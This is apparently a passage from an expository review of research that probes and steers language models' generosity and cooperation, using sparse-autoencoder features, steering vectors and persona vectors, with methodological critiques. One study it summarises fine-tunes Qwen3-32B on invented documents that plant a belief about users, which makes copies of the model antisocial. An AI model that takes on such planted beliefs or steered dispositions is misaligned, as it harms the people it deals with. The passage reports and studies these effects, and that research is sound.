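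The dependence on orientation was fairly weak, though. At these rates, if both players had a score of 37°, about 10% of games would reach the equal split, well below the rate for people of all orientations. Some of the imprecision comes from the slider, which gives the same score of 37° to anyone who chooses consistently and has an orientation between about 23° and 45°. The thresholds for the last four moves all lie in that range.

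The instructions also named the category, so it's unclear how much the models relied on the six choices and how much on a word like "prosocial". Leaving out the label would test that. The same question applies to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, where players assigned low angles also rejected more trades.

### From one word to 2,048 features

Changing a model's instructions changes its behavior but doesn't show how the model produces that behavior. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations responsible for generosity. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, and the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 and the other has no say. They measured giving as the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

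The prompts differed in a single word. The model gave away 49.1% on average when prompted as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, compared with about 28% for people. Most of the difference between the two prompts therefore comes from the word "selfish".

A language model's activations mix many signals. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and many features correspond to something recognisable. The dictionaries for the model's 32 layers contain about 8.4 million features in total.

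They narrowed these down as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract the activations under "selfish" from those under "generous".
2. Score each feature by how far this difference points along the feature's direction.
3. Repeat with eight variations of the prompts, such as a different sum of money or "egoistic" in place of "selfish".
4. Keep the features that score highly, and with the same sign, for all nine pairs of prompts.
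5. Rank those by average score and take the top 2,048.

Many of the features promoted recognisable words in the model's output. Some promoted "zero" or "minimal", others "split" or "equal", and others "hate" or "sad".

Zhang and colleagues then checked which features affected giving. They ran the "generous" prompt but replaced some features' activations with their values from the "selfish" prompt. They grouped the features by whether these were more active on questions about reasoning and arithmetic or on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. Replacing the 328 features in the reasoning group cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing the 327 in the other group cut it by 1.0, hardly more than the 0.6 for a random set of the remaining candidates.

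In a separate comparison, swapping features linked to words like "zero" and "split" greatly changed how much the model gave, while swapping features linked to emotional words had little effect. Both groups had passed the same screening, so a feature could differ reliably between the generous and selfish prompts without having much effect on giving.

### What the steering vector moved

Swapping activations requires a matching prompt to copy from. A steering vector doesn't. It is a fixed direction that the experimenter adds to the activations while the model works on any prompt. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from the 655 features in the two groups:

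steering vector = sum over features of (activation under "generous" − activation under "selfish") × feature's direction

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Suppose there are only two features. The first has an activation of 3 under "generous" and 1 under "selfish", and the second has activations of 0 and 2. The steering vector is then twice the first feature's direction minus twice the second's. A positive α pushes the model toward the generous pattern and a negative α toward the selfish one. Each layer has its own vector, and the researchers left out the first and last layers.

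With a neutral prompt, giving in the dictator game rose steadily with α. The same vector also worked in games that weren't used to derive it. In the trust game, where the other player again receives triple the amount sent, the model invested 16.4% of its $100 by default, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected direction.

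The vector affects behaviour in several games, but it may not do so by making the model give more weight to the other player's outcome. A selfish investor who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled money should send everything. A higher investment could therefore come from more trust instead of more generosity.

The ultimatum game gives clearer evidence against reading the vector as an orientation. When the model was the responder, steering toward generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a player at any angle from 0° to 90° should accept any offer. Demanding a larger share is consistent with a preference for equal splits, and some of the features promote words for equal splits.

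A vector that simply made the model answer with larger numbers would produce the same pattern, because in all of these games the answer is one number and a larger number counts as more generous or fairer.

Zhang and colleagues ran placebo tests to rule this out. They steered the model while it answered three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat when the two cost $12 together. The answers hardly changed. That is evidence against steering simply making the model give larger numbers, but these puzzles have correct answers, and modest steering won't much change an answer the model is nearly certain of. Asking the model how much of the $100 it would keep would be a more convincing test, because real generosity should lower that number.

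Another check is to vary how much the recipient gets for each dollar the model gives up. At $4, giving is worthwhile for orientations above 14°, and at 25 cents, only for those above 76°. Steering increased giving in both cases, and Zhang and colleagues report similar results for multipliers from 0.1 to 10. If the vector added weight to the other player's money, the multiplier should greatly affect how much steering increases giving.

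In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector for a different model, Qwen 2.5-7B, without a sparse autoencoder. They averaged the model's activations over its altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas and subtracted the average over its non-altruistic ones. Adding three times this vector raised the model's dictator-game gift from $15 to $55. It also increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where the model answers with a word rather than a number.

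Steering toward selfishness worked less well. A small push in that direction slightly reduced giving, but a larger one increased it. The social value orientation angle puts selfish and prosocial choices on a single scale, but this model's activations may not be organized that way.

Sun and Zhang also found that the model's language could change more than its choices. In a game where the model owed another player compensation, the strongest setting tripled another language model's ratings of how altruistic its answers were, but raised the amount it offered by only half. A separate vector for expecting altruism from others changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct, much as motives and expectations are in people.

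### A difference that hardly moved the money

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) report an internal difference that is easy to see but has little effect on behaviour. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented documents about how people use AI. The documents described most users as trying to help others for the "prosocial" copies, and as exploiting others for the "antisocial" copies. The training did not reward the models for being kind or unkind themselves.

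The models' behaviour changed anyway. Kumar and colleagues put one antisocial or prosocial model in a group with four ordinary ones, and the five shared a lake of fish in a game much like Harvest. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial model sustained the fishery for the full 12 months, but 14 groups with a prosocial model did.

In a trust game with $10 to invest, the antisocial models sent less than the prosocial ones, and this seems to be mostly because they trusted the other player less. After ten rounds in which the other player had returned very little, antisocial models sent that player $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided how much came back, they sent $7.19, although the other player still kept whatever was not returned. A model that placed no value, or a negative value, on the other player's money would have had no reason to send so much.

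Kumar and colleagues then asked whether emotion-related activations explained the gap. They used text labelled with six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) to find a direction for each in the original model's activations. The prosocial and antisocial models differed along all six. The researchers then combined the directions for the four negative emotions, subtracted the one for joy, and measured where each model's activations fell along the resulting direction just before it answered.

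The two kinds of model were 3.6 standard deviations apart on this combined measure. If the readings followed a normal distribution, a simple cut-off would sort about 96% of them correctly.

Steering along the same direction barely changed how much the models sent. Without steering, the prosocial models sent $5.74 on average and the antisocial ones $4.08, a gap of $1.66. Steering toward negative emotion, strongly enough to move the reading by nearly twice the natural difference, lowered these amounts by only $0.05 or $0.06. Even steering by up to four times the natural difference changed transfers by at most $0.13.

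The modest pushes show that the natural difference along this direction explains very little of the gap, though they don't rule out emotion-related activity in other layers or directions. Much stronger pushes changed transfers by up to $1.31 in the same layers and by more in some others. An experimenter who used only those might have concluded that negative emotion explains the antisocial models' behaviour. Steering along a direction for the models' personas changed transfers by no more than $0.09, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

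Adding a vector at several layers can shift activations by more than the nominal amount, because each layer passes its change on to the next. Kumar and colleagues added nominally one natural difference at each of three layers and measured a shift of about 1.9 times that difference. Zhang and colleagues added their vector at up to 30 layers, so even with α = 1 the total shift could be much larger than the difference between a generous and a selfish prompt. The jump to 43.2% may therefore overstate the effect of that difference alone.

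The same check would be useful for SVO agents. A researcher who finds a direction that separates the activations of 75° agents from those of 0° agents should measure how far apart the two groups are along it during normal play, then shift an agent's activations by about that amount. If a much larger shift changes how much the agent cleans, that shows only that the direction can affect cleaning, not that it explains why prosocial agents clean more.

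### Words and stated payoffs

These results don't transfer directly to agents trained in games. Language models learned from human writing, including stories about generous people and probably economics, so they could have a direction for generosity before anyone asks them to divide money. An agent in Cleanup learns without any text, so anything similar in its network must have developed from playing the game and learning from its rewards.

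Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show how much a language model's cooperation can depend on the names of the moves. They had four models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one Madhushani and colleagues used. The three larger models cooperated every time. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square" and the payoffs kept the same, those models cooperated only 36–52% of the time. In six other dilemmas with randomly chosen payoffs and neutral names, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. A player with a fixed orientation would have made the same choices when only the names changed.

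The fourth and smallest model, Llama-3-8B, mostly defected in the original game. Its internal leaning toward "Cooperate" still rose sharply in the late layers, but the final layer reversed it. With neutral names, the rise disappeared.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos fixed the model's activations along one direction in one layer, and the probability of cooperating rose from 0% to 92.5% across the range of values they tried. But adding the same direction in a stag hunt made the model less likely to choose the cooperative move. If the direction represented valuing the other player's payoff, it should have had the opposite effect. When the researchers repeated their extraction method on new prompts, they also got a different direction, and fixing the activations along it barely affected the choice. A direction that controls cooperation in one game may therefore have little to do with social value orientation.

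The second obstacle is that the prompt states the payoffs. In the Centipede Game, it lists both players' points for every possible ending, so a probe that decoded the co-player's payoff from a language model's activations might only be recovering information stated in the prompt. An agent in Cleanup gets no such list. It sees part of the map and has to learn from experience that clean water leads to apples for others, so finding the co-players' outcomes in its hidden state would show that it had learned something its input didn't contain.

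Zhang and colleagues could build their vector by subtraction because both sets of activations came from one network, whereas a selfish and a prosocial SVO agent are usually separate networks. Their method would suit agents that receive their orientation as an input, such as the early version of Peng and colleagues' simulated drivers. A researcher could replay the same traffic with the angle set to 0° and then to 75°, subtract the first hidden state from the second, and use the average difference as a steering vector. The researcher could then add the vector to a driver set to 0° and vary only how much another car gains when the driver gives way. If the vector encodes a weight on others' outcomes, the driver should give way more often when the other car has more to gain. If the driver gives way more often but the increase is the same however much the other car gains, the vector has only made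 the driver more timid.
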